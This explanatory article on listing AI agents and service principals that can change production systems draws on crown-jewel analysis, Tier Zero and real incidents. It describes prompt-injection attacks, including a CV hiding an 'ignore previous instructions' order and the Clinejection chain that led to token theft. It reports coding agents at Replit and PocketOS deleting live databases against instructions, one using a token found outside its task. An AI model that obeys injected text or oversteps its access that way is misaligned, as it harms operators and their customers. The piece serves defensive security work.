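# Listing every AI agent and service principal that can change production systems

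## What AI agents, service principals and production write access are

Companies give much of their routine work to software that runs without a person operating it, from scripts that copy data overnight to AI agents that answer customers. These programs sign in to other systems with their own identities, some of which can change the live systems the business runs on. Some security teams list every identity that can do this and guard those identities as closely as the organisation's most valuable assets. The practice has no single known origin. It draws on crown-jewel analysis, which identifies the systems and data whose loss would most harm an organisation, on the separation of the most powerful accounts from everyday ones, and on inventories of non-human identities, which are the identities that software uses.

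Suppose a retailer puts an AI agent on its support desk. A customer writes that a parcel went to an old address. The agent reads the message, finds the customer's record, corrects the address and replies. To reach the record, it signs in to the customer database as a service principal, an account that belongs to an application rather than a person. It presents a certificate to show that it may use the account. The database lets the account read and update every customer record.

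People tend to call this whole arrangement "the agent", which runs together the agent, its identity, its credential and its permissions.

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with limited human intervention. Microsoft's *What are agent identities* divides an agent into a model that makes decisions, an orchestration layer that repeats the cycle of reading, reasoning and acting until the agent reaches its goal or a stopping point, a memory, and the tools. The tools matter most here because a chatbot without them can give a customer a wrong answer but cannot alter the customer's record.

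An agent's identity is the account it signs in as. A credential is a password, key, token or certificate that lets anyone who holds it act as that identity. Permissions are attached to the identity and determine what it is allowed to do.

The retailer can change any one of these without changing the rest. It can switch to a newer model while the account still reaches every record, or replace a stolen certificate without narrowing the account's permissions. Deleting the agent may not delete its permissions either. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Identity*, permissions that name a deleted agent remain in the access policies as inactive grants until somebody removes them. A thief who copies the certificate can use the account without going through the agent.

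The agent must pass two checks before it can act on the record. Authentication uses the certificate to establish which identity is signing in. Authorisation establishes whether that identity may perform the action requested. A system can identify an agent correctly and still allow it to do something it shouldn't. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with five other security agencies in 2026, includes a scenario about a support-ticket agent much like the retailer's. The organisation grants broad access at start-up, and the agent keeps relying on it. When an attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component, the agent can still call sensitive account functions that ought to need a fresh check for each request.

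### What Microsoft, Amazon and Google call these identities

"Service principal" is Microsoft's term. A developer registers an application once in Entra ID, Microsoft's directory service, and every organisation that uses the application gets its own service principal. This sets what the application can do in that organisation. Microsoft's *App objects and service principals* gives the example of a human-resources application that one company builds and two others adopt. Each adopter has its own service principal, with the permissions its administrators approved. A company's directory therefore holds service principals for software that other firms wrote, and these are easy to forget when drawing up a list.

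The nearest equivalent on Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the identity and access management (IAM) role. A program assumes the role and receives temporary credentials that carry the role's permissions. AWS uses "service principal" to mean the fixed name of one of its own services, such as its load balancer. A customer writes that name into a role's policy to let the service assume the role. An engineer who searches an AWS account for "service principals" will find Amazon's services and may miss the roles that their own company's software uses.

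Google's equivalent is the service account. Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* defines it as an account typically used by an application or computing workload rather than a person, though it has an email address like a person's account. From here on, "service principal" covers the Amazon and Google versions too.

### Several identities, shared identities and borrowed ones

One agent can use more than one identity or credential. On Google's cloud, the retailer's agent might use its own identity for the customer database and an API key (a secret string that a service accepts as proof of who is calling) for an outside delivery firm. On Microsoft's platform, an agent can have a user account as well as its agent identity, because some systems accept only user accounts. Microsoft treats the two as separate kinds of principal, so an access rule for one does not cover the other.

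Agents also commonly share credentials. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. These figures are second-hand and deserve some caution, but if they are roughly right, counting identities will not tell most companies how many agents they have. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving each agent a distinct identity with its own keys or certificates.

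Even that may leave agents sharing a credential. Microsoft's *Agent identities* explains that an agent identity in its scheme has no credential of its own and relies on a "blueprint", a template for creating agents, to obtain its tokens. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a security perspective* (2026) points out that a compromise of the blueprint's credentials may therefore affect every agent identity under it.

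An agent may also act on behalf of a user through delegated access. It then uses rights that the user holds and has passed on to it, and its token names the user as subject and the agent as actor. For example, if a supervisor who can close customer accounts delegates that right to the support agent, the agent can close accounts too, even though its own service principal cannot. Anyone who checked only the agent's own permissions would miss this access.

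### Production, least privilege and standing access

Production means the live systems and data that an organisation and its customers depend on. The retailer's customer database is part of production, but a copy full of made-up customers that developers use to test the next version of the agent is not. Direct write access is permission to create, change or delete something in production. Indirect write access is the ability to gain that permission or trigger its use, for example by reading another identity's credential.

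Least privilege is the rule that an identity should have only the permissions its task requires. The retailer has broken this rule by letting its address-correction agent change every field in every customer's record, when the agent only needs to change the address of the customer who wrote in. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a similar example of an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

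The retailer's agent also has standing access, which is permission that an identity holds even when it isn't doing a task. Its service principal can rewrite the customer database when no tickets are open. Short-lived credentials alone do not remove standing access. Google Cloud gives each agent a certificate that lasts 24 hours and renews it automatically. This limits how long a stolen copy is useful, but the agent keeps its permission to update records after each renewal.

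Just-in-time access replaces standing access by granting access for a task and removing it afterwards. In *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026), Okta, which sells identity products, describes a demonstration it built in which a security analyst directed an agent to investigate a production server. The agent held no standing credentials for production. After the analyst signed in, Okta's system issued a certificate for that session and created a local account on the server, then removed the account when the session ended. Getting from the analyst's browser to a working session took 37 seconds. The agent could read the server but not change it.

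### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter's AI system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text to a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model treats the text as an instruction. Security researchers call this version indirect because the attacker has no direct access to the AI system. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the underlying fault as a mismatch of authority, since the author of a web page has the right to decide what the page contains but not what a visiting agent does next.

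Prompt injection is hard to prevent because a language model receives instructions and data as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Databases had a comparable weakness, which developers can now fix by keeping commands and data apart. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection in the same way.

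*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which now have successors. The organisers treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind, because contestants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they were trying to cause, which a real attacker usually wouldn't. Even so, anyone can send a support desk 200 messages, which at a 0.5% rate would produce one success on average.

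AWS's *The confused deputy problem* defines the problem as somebody without permission for an action getting a more privileged party to perform it. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, gives an early example, a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates code for the machine to run, had permission to write usage statistics to its own directory, which also held the company's billing file. A user asked the compiler to save some debugging output and named the billing file as the destination. The user wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, and it overwrote the billing data.

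According to Hardy, the code that saved the output was correct when its programmers wrote it, but it became wrong on the day somebody gave the compiler an extra permission.

A plain request can confuse a deputy, just as prompt injection can. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an insider outside the privileged IT group asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. Heaton (2026) describes a milder, real case in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* The researcher Inti De Ceukelaire got customer-service chatbots to send what amounted to phishing emails from a company's own address by misusing the feature that emails customers a copy of the chat.

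### What an agent adds to an ordinary service account

An agent is a program and a service account is an identity, and many agents sign in through service accounts. It is more useful to compare an agent with an ordinary script that might use the same account.

If a nightly script used the retailer's service principal, it would have permission to update every field of every record, but its code would only copy corrected addresses from the delivery firm's file. The other permissions would go unused unless somebody rewrote the code, exploited a flaw in it or stole the certificate. If the agent used the same service principal, it would choose its actions as it went, so it might do anything that its tools and permissions allow, and a sentence in a customer's message may be enough to trigger it. David C therefore recommends judging the damage that an injected instruction could do by assuming that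 the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools.

An agent can also do damage without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might switch off security updates to avoid restarts. An agent can respond to the same input with different actions on different days, so a clean test run is weaker evidence than it would be for a script. Otsuka and colleagues write that a credential can verify what an agent is without guaranteeing what it will do.

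An agent's purpose does have some effect on what it will do. Most of the attacks in the competition failed, and in Okta's testing the model reliably caught requests to read the server's password file. But a request to analyse a map of a program's memory sounded like normal investigative work, and after a few attempts the model agreed to try it. A rule on the server blocked the command. Okta sells the product that enforced the rule, so it benefits from this account, but the reasoning applies to any vendor's product because the rule did not depend on the model's judgment. A reviewer can read a script's code to find out what it can do to production, but an agent has no equivalent text, so its permissions are a better guide than its job description.

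### What the writer list contains

A production writer is any agent or service principal with direct or indirect write access to production, and the writer list is the inventory of all of them. The list includes the retailer's support agent and the service principal it signs in as. It also includes the service principal behind the nightly script, because anyone who stole its certificate could use every permission it holds. An agent that can write only by using a user's permissions is included too. Okta's read-only investigator is not, unless it can read something that would let it write.

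The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a trusted registry of agents and denying access to any agent or key that is missing from it. Unlike such a registry, the writer list leaves out agents that cannot change production and includes ordinary software that has no AI model in it.

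## How the list differs from a traditional crown-jewel list

The retailer's crown-jewel list, which covers the assets it would be hurt most by losing, might contain its customer database, its payment system and the software that runs its warehouse. The writer list contains the identities that could harm those assets. A company therefore has to compile the two lists differently, and leaving something off the writer list has different consequences from leaving something off the crown-jewel list.

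### How MITRE's Crown Jewels Analysis works

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, has a well-documented method for drawing up a crown-jewel list. Its *Crown Jewels Analysis* starts from the problem of an intruder who stays inside a network for a long time. Designing every machine to keep working through such an attack would cost too much, so the operator needs to know which machines its mission cannot do without. US Air Force, Navy and Missile Defense Agency projects have used the method for years.

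*Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA) for Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (Kertzner, Carter and Hahn, 2022) describes a four-layer map that analysts build for sites such as refineries and power networks. The top layer holds mission objectives, the outcomes the site exists to produce, such as uninterrupted power for critical systems. The second layer holds the operational tasks that achieve each objective, such as collecting readings from equipment. Those tasks rely on the system functions in the third layer, such as polling devices for data or checking users' identities. The bottom layer holds the assets that perform those functions, including controllers, servers, workstations and network gateways.

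The analysts then give each link a weight, which expresses how badly the item above would suffer if the item below failed. The scale has four levels:

- Level I is total mission failure.
- Level II is significant degradation.
- Level III is a partial loss that people can work around.
- Level IV is little or no loss.

Fitzpatrick (2021), in *Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA)*, adapts the method to hospitals facing ransomware and turns the levels into default scores of 95, 70, 30 and 0. (One of the example slides uses 75 in place of 70.)

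Objectives also need weights. Senior managers compare them two at a time and judge how much more important one is than the other. The Analytic Hierarchy Process converts these judgments into weights that add up to one. In Fitzpatrick's hospital example, the weights are 0.348 for delivering care, 0.279 for meeting standards, 0.199 for fair access and 0.174 for staying cost-effective.

Once the map is complete, software simulates each asset failing in turn and follows the effects upwards. An asset is a crown jewel if its failure would make a major objective fail. Kertzner and colleagues give the example of a gateway that connects an electricity supplier's control equipment to its ordinary computer network. If the gateway fails, staff can no longer monitor distribution properly, which could make the power supply less safe. That is a Level II result, so the gateway would not normally count as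 a crown jewel. Fitzpatrick describes a stricter setting that treats every degradation as a failure. Analysts use it where lives are at stake, as in crewed spaceflight.

### A small example

Suppose the retailer has two objectives, fulfilling orders and answering customers, and its managers judge the first three times as important as the second. The weights are then 0.75 and 0.25. Staff score how stopping each of two tasks would affect each objective.

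| Task that stops | Effect on fulfilling orders (weight 0.75) | Effect on answering customers (weight 0.25) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatching parcels | 95 | 0 | 71.25 |
| Handling support tickets | 30 | 95 | 46.25 |

The 30 reflects the parcels that would go to old addresses until staff telephoned the customers. The analysts divide each average by their total, 117.5, which gives the tasks weights of 0.61 and 0.39. They repeat the calculation for the functions under each task, then for the assets under each function.

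Fitzpatrick cautions that these weights show general importance and don't measure impact on their own, so the simulation is still needed. If the customer database fails, nobody can look up a delivery address and orders go unfulfilled, which makes the database a crown jewel. If the support agent fails, staff answer the tickets by hand. This is slower, but both objectives are still met, so the agent is not a crown jewel.

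Although the retailer could manage without its agent, an attacker who controlled the agent's service principal could rewrite every record in the customer database and cause the same failure that put the database on the list. The simulation misses this risk because it only tests what happens when the agent stops working.

MITRE's definition allows for that second test. It covers an asset's "failure to perform as intended" as well as its outright failure, and Kertzner and colleagues include control systems that could make an objective fail if an attacker compromised them. An analyst who applied this wording could add the agent, but nothing in the map would prompt them to. The map's links record what each item needs to work, and the customer database works without the agent, so no link connects them.

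### NIST's version

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a similar method. *Criticality Analysis Process Model* (Paulsen, Boyens and colleagues, 2018) responds to official guidance that told agencies to work out what was critical without explaining how. It compares methods from fields such as safety engineering and supply-chain management, and combines them into five processes.

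The organisation first defines its procedure. A programme manager then identifies the most important workflows, a system designer identifies the systems they use, and an engineer identifies the critical components in those systems. For bought-in products, the supplier may do some of the engineer's work. The fifth step works from the bottom up, tracing how a malfunctioning or compromised component would affect its system and then the whole programme. This can reveal connections between components that the earlier steps missed. The reviewers set the final criticality levels for systems and components after this step, taking into account the controls that already protect them.

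NIST's method is a little closer to the writer list because it explicitly considers compromised components. But it still starts with what the organisation needs and works down to technology, so it is easy to miss an identity that can damage a system without supporting it.

### The two lists side by side

| | Crown-jewel list | Writer list |
|---|---|---|
| What it lists | Systems and data to protect | AI agents and service principals able to change production |
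| Question asked | What would hurt the organisation most if it failed? | Which software identities can change production, directly or indirectly? |
| Source of the answers | Interviews with managers, specialists and IT staff | Permission data, which owners then help to explain |
| Length | Short, usually a fraction of the assets examined | As long as the permissions make it |
| Rate of change | Slow, as objectives and major systems change | Fast, as teams add agents and grant permissions |
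| Result of an omission | One important asset gets only ordinary protection | An attacker has an unwatched route to an asset that seems well protected |

Interviews suit the crown-jewel list because no computer system records how much a hospital or a shop depends on a particular server. In Fitzpatrick's procedure, senior managers decide the objectives, senior specialists help with the tasks, and IT staff and operators identify the functions and assets. Kertzner and colleagues observe that often no single person understands everything that depends on an asset, so analysts have to combine several people's knowledge.

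Interviews are a weaker way to find writers than checking the database's permission settings. The retailer's support manager would probably mention the agent if asked what can change the customer database, but the nightly script is easier to forget, particularly if the engineer who wrote it has left. The permission settings include both. Staff can still explain what an identity is for and whether it still needs its access, which permission data seldom shows.

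Fitzpatrick's typical hospital model has 3 to 6 objectives, 20 to 100 tasks, 25 to 125 functions and 40 to 200 assets. Analysts examine those assets and find that only some are crown jewels. The writer list has no comparable natural limit on its length, since dozens of identities may be able to change one important database. Managers can shorten the list by removing permissions, but not by deciding that only the top ten matter.

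Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first job seems to involve only reading. When the team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, they grant it broad write access rather than redesigning the role. The agent can change production from that day and belongs on the list, even though the company's objectives and crown jewels have not changed.

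The two lists differ most in what happens when something is left off. If the retailer leaves its warehouse software off the crown-jewel list, its payment system is no less safe, but if it misses an identity that can change the payment system, an attacker can use that identity however carefully the company guards the others. A partial writer list still has some value, since the company can watch or restrict every identity on it. But the company should try to find all the writers to any given asset, and it would do better to list every writer to its three most important systems than half the writers to thirty.

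### Why the writer list needs the asset list

Permission data can show that an identity may delete a database, but not how important the database is. Suppose one of the retailer's service principals can rewrite customer records and another can replace the photographs on its careers page. Both are production writers, and their permissions may look much alike. The retailer needs its crown-jewel list to know which one to deal with first. Microsoft's *Secure and govern privileged access* likewise treats control over privileged access as a key part of protecting critical assets.

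A company that already has a MITRE-style map could add a fifth layer below the assets, listing the identities that can change each one. The support agent would then link up to the customer database, the address look-up, the dispatch of parcels and the fulfilment of orders. The new links would need a different scoring question, because the support agent would score 30 on "What happens if this identity stops working?" but 95 on "What is the worst this identity could do to the asset?"

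The writer list can also correct the crown-jewel list. Fitzpatrick notes that simulated failures sometimes reveal little-used assets that healthcare depends on. Permissions can also point to such assets. If a dozen service principals write to a server that nobody mentioned in the interviews, the analysts have good reason to go back and ask what it does.

Security guidance can easily treat crown jewels and AI agents separately. *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (Evron, Mogull and Lee, 2026), a Cloud Security Alliance briefing whose draft was edited by 250 heads of security, covers an organisation's crown jewels and lists unmanaged AI agents as a separate risk. It also gives advice on agents near production. But a head of security could name every crown jewel and count every agent without knowing which agents can change which crown jewels, which is what the writer list records.

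### Account tiers, the nearest precedent

Security teams were ranking identities by what they control long before AI agents. Many companies run their Windows networks through Active Directory, a Microsoft product that holds the accounts and determines what each may use. An attacker who takes over the directory can usually take over everything that relies on it. Microsoft designed its tier model to stop attackers from using an ordinary account to gain that level of control. The highest tier, Tier 0, was for the accounts and machines that control the directory.

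Tier 0 proved hard to define. In *What is Tier Zero*, Shamir and Kohler (2023) and their colleague Jonas Bülow Knudsen point out that Microsoft's definition opened with "direct control" but then included indirect control. The definition also left unclear where to put an account that controlled every asset but one. All three worked at SpecterOps, which sells software that maps the routes an attacker could take to the most powerful accounts.

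SpecterOps' *Getting Started with BHE* (2025) still defines Tier Zero as "a set of assets in control of enterprise identities and their security dependencies". A security dependency is anything that another component relies on to stay secure. If A controls B and B controls C, then A controls C. For example, a domain controller, the server that runs Active Directory, may be a virtual machine, and anyone who compromises its host computer can then compromise the domain controller. Some security monitoring tools let analysts run commands on every computer the tools protect, so if a company installs one on a domain controller, whoever controls the tool also controls the directory.

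An identity's name can give little hint of this power. Members of Windows' built-in Backup Operators group can read all the files on a domain controller to back them up. Shamir and Kohler explain that a member could use this access to copy the domain controller's own credentials and take over the whole domain.

SpecterOps' *Tier Zero members* describes how to compile the list. The company's software begins with built-in groups and roles that have full control, finds the accounts inside them, and adds the containers and policies that govern those accounts. Staff then add systems the software cannot reliably identify, such as the servers that issue certificates, along with their service accounts. In a second phase, they look for anything that can run code on a Tier Zero machine. A server that distributes software updates to domain controllers qualifies, because an attacker could use it to install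 malicious software on them.

A team compiling a writer list can use the same procedure to find indirect write access, but it starts from control of production, whereas Tier Zero starts from control of the identity system. The retailer's support agent controls no other identities, so it falls outside Tier Zero even though it could ruin every customer record. The software identities in Tier Zero belong on the writer list because they could give themselves or others permission to change production. Tier Zero also includes human administrators, who are not on the writer list.

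Microsoft has since replaced the tiers with its *Enterprise access model*, which divides a company's technology into three planes. The control plane governs who may use what and replaces Tier 0. The management plane contains the tools IT staff use to run systems across the company, and the data/workload plane contains the business applications and their data. Microsoft split the old Tier 1 between these last two planes, partly to draw attention to roles with "high intrinsic business value, but limited technical control". The support agent fits that description. Microsoft's *Design an enterprise access architecture* adds AI agents to the model, whether they act for a user or on their own.

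### Whether this is privileged access management renamed

Building a writer list involves some of the same work as privileged access management, the established practice of finding an organisation's most powerful accounts, protecting their credentials and controlling their use. *Phase 1*, a Microsoft guide to securing identity systems that is reproduced on an outside website, begins with a complete inventory of privileged identities. It tells administrators to look inside groups for service principals as well as users, and to include roles that lead only indirectly to control of the whole directory.

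The two practices differ in which identities they count as privileged. In its guidance on designing privileged access, Microsoft justifies the effort by citing control over the identity system, management interfaces and enforcement mechanisms that protect everything else. The support agent controls none of these. Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* treats protecting an application's service accounts from attack as outside the scope of access control, like data backups. Microsoft says a complete security strategy needs such protection, but an administrator who follows only the privileged-access strategy could leave it to somebody else.

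Many of the usual safeguards also depend on the privileged user being a person. Microsoft's *Establish a privileged access strategy* advises people to use separate accounts and devices for administrative work, and to keep that work away from email and web browsing, where attackers often get in. A human administrator can read email on one laptop and manage servers from another. The support agent's job is to read messages from strangers and change records in response, so the retailer cannot separate those two tasks without redesigning the agent.

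So the objection is right about the methods but wrong about what belongs on the list. A company with a good privileged-access programme should extend it to production writers rather than start a second inventory. Merely renaming the existing inventory could still leave out the support agent.

### Theft by reading and the Salesloft Drift case

A list of identities that can change production systems suits incidents in which one of them deletes or alters live data, whether through compromise or by mistake. It is less suited to attacks that only copy data. The strongest example is the August 2025 theft of data from hundreds of companies through a website chat agent called Drift.

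Drift belongs to Salesloft, which makes sales software. Many of Drift's customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their own customer records. For these connections, Drift held OAuth tokens, which are credentials that let one application use another with permissions a customer has approved. According to the incident notices in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker used the company's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June 2025. The attacker then got into Drift's AWS environment and stole the tokens.

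Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that from 8 August to at least 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat intelligence group, where they work, told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations (*Salesloft OAuth breach via Drift AI*, 2025). The attacker didn't need to trick the chat agent with prompt injection, because the tokens worked without it.

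Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a timeline of the attack. The attacker signed in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and over the next few days counted records, studied how the support team handled cases and checked how many requests the system would accept. On 17 August the attacker copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the evidence. Cloudflare learned of the theft six days later, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it.

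The attacker made a change by deleting the job, but needed only read permission to steal the data. The stolen text included whatever Cloudflare's customers had typed when asking for help, and some had pasted in credentials. Cloudflare searched the text and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all, found no sign of misuse, and reported that the attacker had not compromised its services or infrastructure. Larsen and colleagues think the attacker mainly wanted credentials. After exporting the data, the attacker searched it for AWS keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service.

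The definition of indirect write access partly resolves the objection. If any of the credentials in those support cases allowed changes to live systems, an identity that could read the cases could gain write access and belonged on the writer list. Cloudflare says it neither requests nor requires secrets in support cases, but customers supplied them anyway. The safest rule is to assume that any free-text store people use for troubleshooting may contain credentials. Google's advice to search such stores for secrets is sound, but a search can't find credentials that customers add later.

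This answer doesn't cover the names, email addresses and telephone numbers that the attacker also took. Exposing those can harm people even if nobody changes a live system. A writer list would miss an identity that could copy every customer's contact details from a database containing no credentials.

A separate list of identities that can export confidential data in bulk would work better than adding every identity that can read production to the existing list. Read access is usually much more common than write access, so adding them all would soon make the list too long to guard closely. The company could compile the separate list from the same permission data and rank it using the same crown-jewel list. A law firm might sensibly compile it first, because disclosure may be worse for the firm than corrupted files.

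Drift's customers did not hold the stolen tokens themselves, so the list has to include identities that outside suppliers operate. Each entry also has to record what the identity can reach. Sophos's *Salesloft Drift security incident* (2025) explains that Sophos, a security company, also used Drift but had never connected it directly to Salesforce, which greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data. An entry that gave only the name "Drift" would have looked the same on Sophos's list as on Cloudflare's.

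One supplier may also need several entries. Salesloft at first indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for a separate email connection and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised. Customers could do this quickly only if they already knew which connections they had.

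## How compromised or mistaken identities damage production

The Drift attacker mostly copied data. Someone who controls an identity with write access can also delete a database, publish altered software or give other identities new permissions. An attacker may steal the identity's credential, mislead the agent that uses it with planted text, or compromise a supplier or tool the agent depends on. The agent may also make a mistake without an attacker's involvement. In each case, the production system receives a valid request from an identity with permission to make it, so it carries out the request and usually logs it as ordinary work.

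### Stolen credentials

On 12 January 2024, Microsoft detected an intrusion into its corporate systems by Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and UK governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft (2024) traced the intrusion to an old account in a test tenant, a separate directory not used for live work. The account did not require a second proof of identity at sign-in. The attackers got in by trying a few common passwords against a limited number of accounts, slowly enough to avoid locking any of them.

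The attackers used that account, which should have been nearly worthless, to find and take over an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. They created their own applications and a new user account to approve them. Then they used the old test application to grant their applications the "full_access_as_app" role, which gives access to mailboxes in Microsoft's email service. Their applications signed in and collected corporate email.

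The damage came from the test application's power to grant roles. The application would have been just as useful to the attackers without access to any mailbox. They were spying and mainly changed accounts and permissions, but an attacker who wanted to destroy data would look for the same power.

Little of this looked wrong in the logs. The applications had the permissions they used, and the attackers sent their traffic through home internet connections shared with ordinary customers, so a list of suspicious addresses would have been little help. Microsoft's investigators found the activity by reviewing email-service logs with a good knowledge of how this group works, which few companies could count on being able to do.

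A writer list could have exposed the test application before the attack, though it would not have stopped the password guessing. The team compiling the list would have needed to start from the corporate directory and ask what could grant roles there. A team that began by setting aside everything labelled "test" would have missed the application. Once it was listed, someone would have had to explain why a test application needed that power. After the attack, Microsoft advised checking the privileges of every user and service principal, looking hardest at those that are unknown, no longer in use or unfit for their purpose. The attackers' new applications would also have stood out against an up-to-date list, because no team had requested them and they had full access to mailboxes.

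### Agents misled by what they read

An attacker can use prompt injection without a credential, just by sending text to an agent that reads text from strangers.

In December 2025, Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant, began using an agent to sort the problem reports that users file on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the workflow copied its title into the agent's instructions. Security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) showed in *Clinejection* that a title could get the agent to install a software package, which could run an attacker's code on the machine running the agent.

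The sorting agent had no permission to publish Cline's software, but its job shared a cache with the job that published Cline's nightly releases. GitHub's build system uses this cache to store files so that jobs don't have to download them repeatedly. An attacker could leave altered files in the cache, wait for the nightly job to load them, and copy that job's publishing tokens.

Khan published the finding on 9 February 2026, and Cline removed the workflow that day. Cline also tried to revoke the exposed tokens, but deleted the wrong one for npm, the public registry from which programmers download JavaScript packages. On 17 February, somebody used the surviving token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. For about eight hours, anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent they had not asked for. Khan believes the intruder found Khan's test of the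 attack and copied it. The harm was limited because OpenClaw is a genuine product, but the intruder could have used the same token to publish something much worse.

Each step looked normal. The sorting job ran because a user had filed a report, as it always did, the nightly job ran on schedule, and npm received a valid token. To notice a problem, a reviewer would have had to read the report's title or compare the published package with Cline's source code.

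A list of direct permissions would have included the nightly job and its tokens but not the sorting agent. To find the agent, the team would have had to ask what could put files where the nightly job would load them. That discovery would have been alarming, because the agent took instructions from the public. A separate entry for each publishing token might also have helped Cline delete the right one.

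### Compromised suppliers and tools

The September 2025 Shai-Hulud attack also used npm publishing tokens, but it spread by itself. GitHub, which runs npm, learned of it on 14 September and removed more than 500 compromised packages, as it reported in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). The attackers had taken over some package maintainers' accounts and added a malicious script to their packages. The script ran automatically on installation.

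According to an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency on 23 September, the malware then searched the machine for credentials, including GitHub tokens and keys for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services. It sent them to the attacker and posted them in a public GitHub repository. It then signed in to npm as the developer whose machine it was on, added its code to that developer's other packages and published them. Anyone who installed one of those packages could become the next source of infection.

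Victims only had to install an update to be compromised. The attackers needed a publishing token to put code on the machines of everyone who used a package, and the credentials on those machines to go further. On npm, the malicious release looked like a routine update from a known maintainer.

Anyone who maintains a package used in the retailer's website can change production indirectly. Listing all these maintainers would be impractical, since one application may depend on hundreds of packages whose maintainers the retailer has never heard of. It makes more sense to list the retailer's own build service, which downloads the packages and installs the finished website on live servers. The retailer controls this service and can find out which credentials it holds.

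A list of these identities would have shortened the recovery from Shai-Hulud, though it would not have kept the worm out. The agency told affected organisations to replace all their developers' credentials immediately. A company that knew which credentials its build machines could read, and what each could change, could start with the ones that reached live systems. Drift's customers also had to replace credentials, in their case ones stolen from a supplier. A company that publishes packages should also list its publishing tokens, because they can be used to change packages that its customers' live systems depend on.

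### Agents' own mistakes

Coding agents deleted live databases in July 2025 and April 2026 without any attacker's help.

In the earlier case, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs applications from plain-language requests. On 18 July, Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the entire database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything (SFist, 2025). He had told the agent to make no more changes without explicit permission. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as saying it had wiped live records for 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

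The freeze was only an instruction to the model. The agent was still connected to the live database and had permission to delete from it, so the deletion went through. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also blamed the agent's access. In a 20 July post that NDTV reproduces, he wrote that an agent in development had deleted production data, which "should never be possible", and that Replit had begun automatically separating development and production databases.

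The Stack thought the affair was overblown, partly because Lemkin had accepted the agent's statement that it couldn't undo the deletion. Masad said that Replit had backups and that a user could restore a whole project with one click. The criticism is fair about the lasting damage, and it is a good reason not to rely on an agent's account of its own accident. But the development agent still shouldn't have had permission to delete the live database. A list of everything that could change production would have shown that permission, and anyone could have questioned it before the experiment started. According to Replit's current documentation, its agent's sessions connect to a development database, while the published application uses the production one.

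The later case is harder because nobody had meant to give the agent access to production. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion of the company's production data to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He explains that a coding agent was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

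The agent hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token for Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but the token could also delete storage. The agent sent one request, which deleted the production database within nine seconds. The backups stored with it seemed to be gone too, and the most recent copy PocketOS could find was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had their bookings.

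Crane also published the agent's "confession", in which it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That may be true, but a model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened. The request is better evidence. It carried a valid token, and Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company's system honoured it just as it would a request from an automated build job. The system checked the token but could not detect that an agent had picked it up somewhere else.

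Crane and Railway disagree about how avoidable this was. Crane says every Railway token had complete power over an account and customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab says Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but admits that the token creation process didn't make the choice clear. Even a token limited to the live project might still have been able to delete that project's storage, though, because those limits concern where a token works rather than what it can do there.

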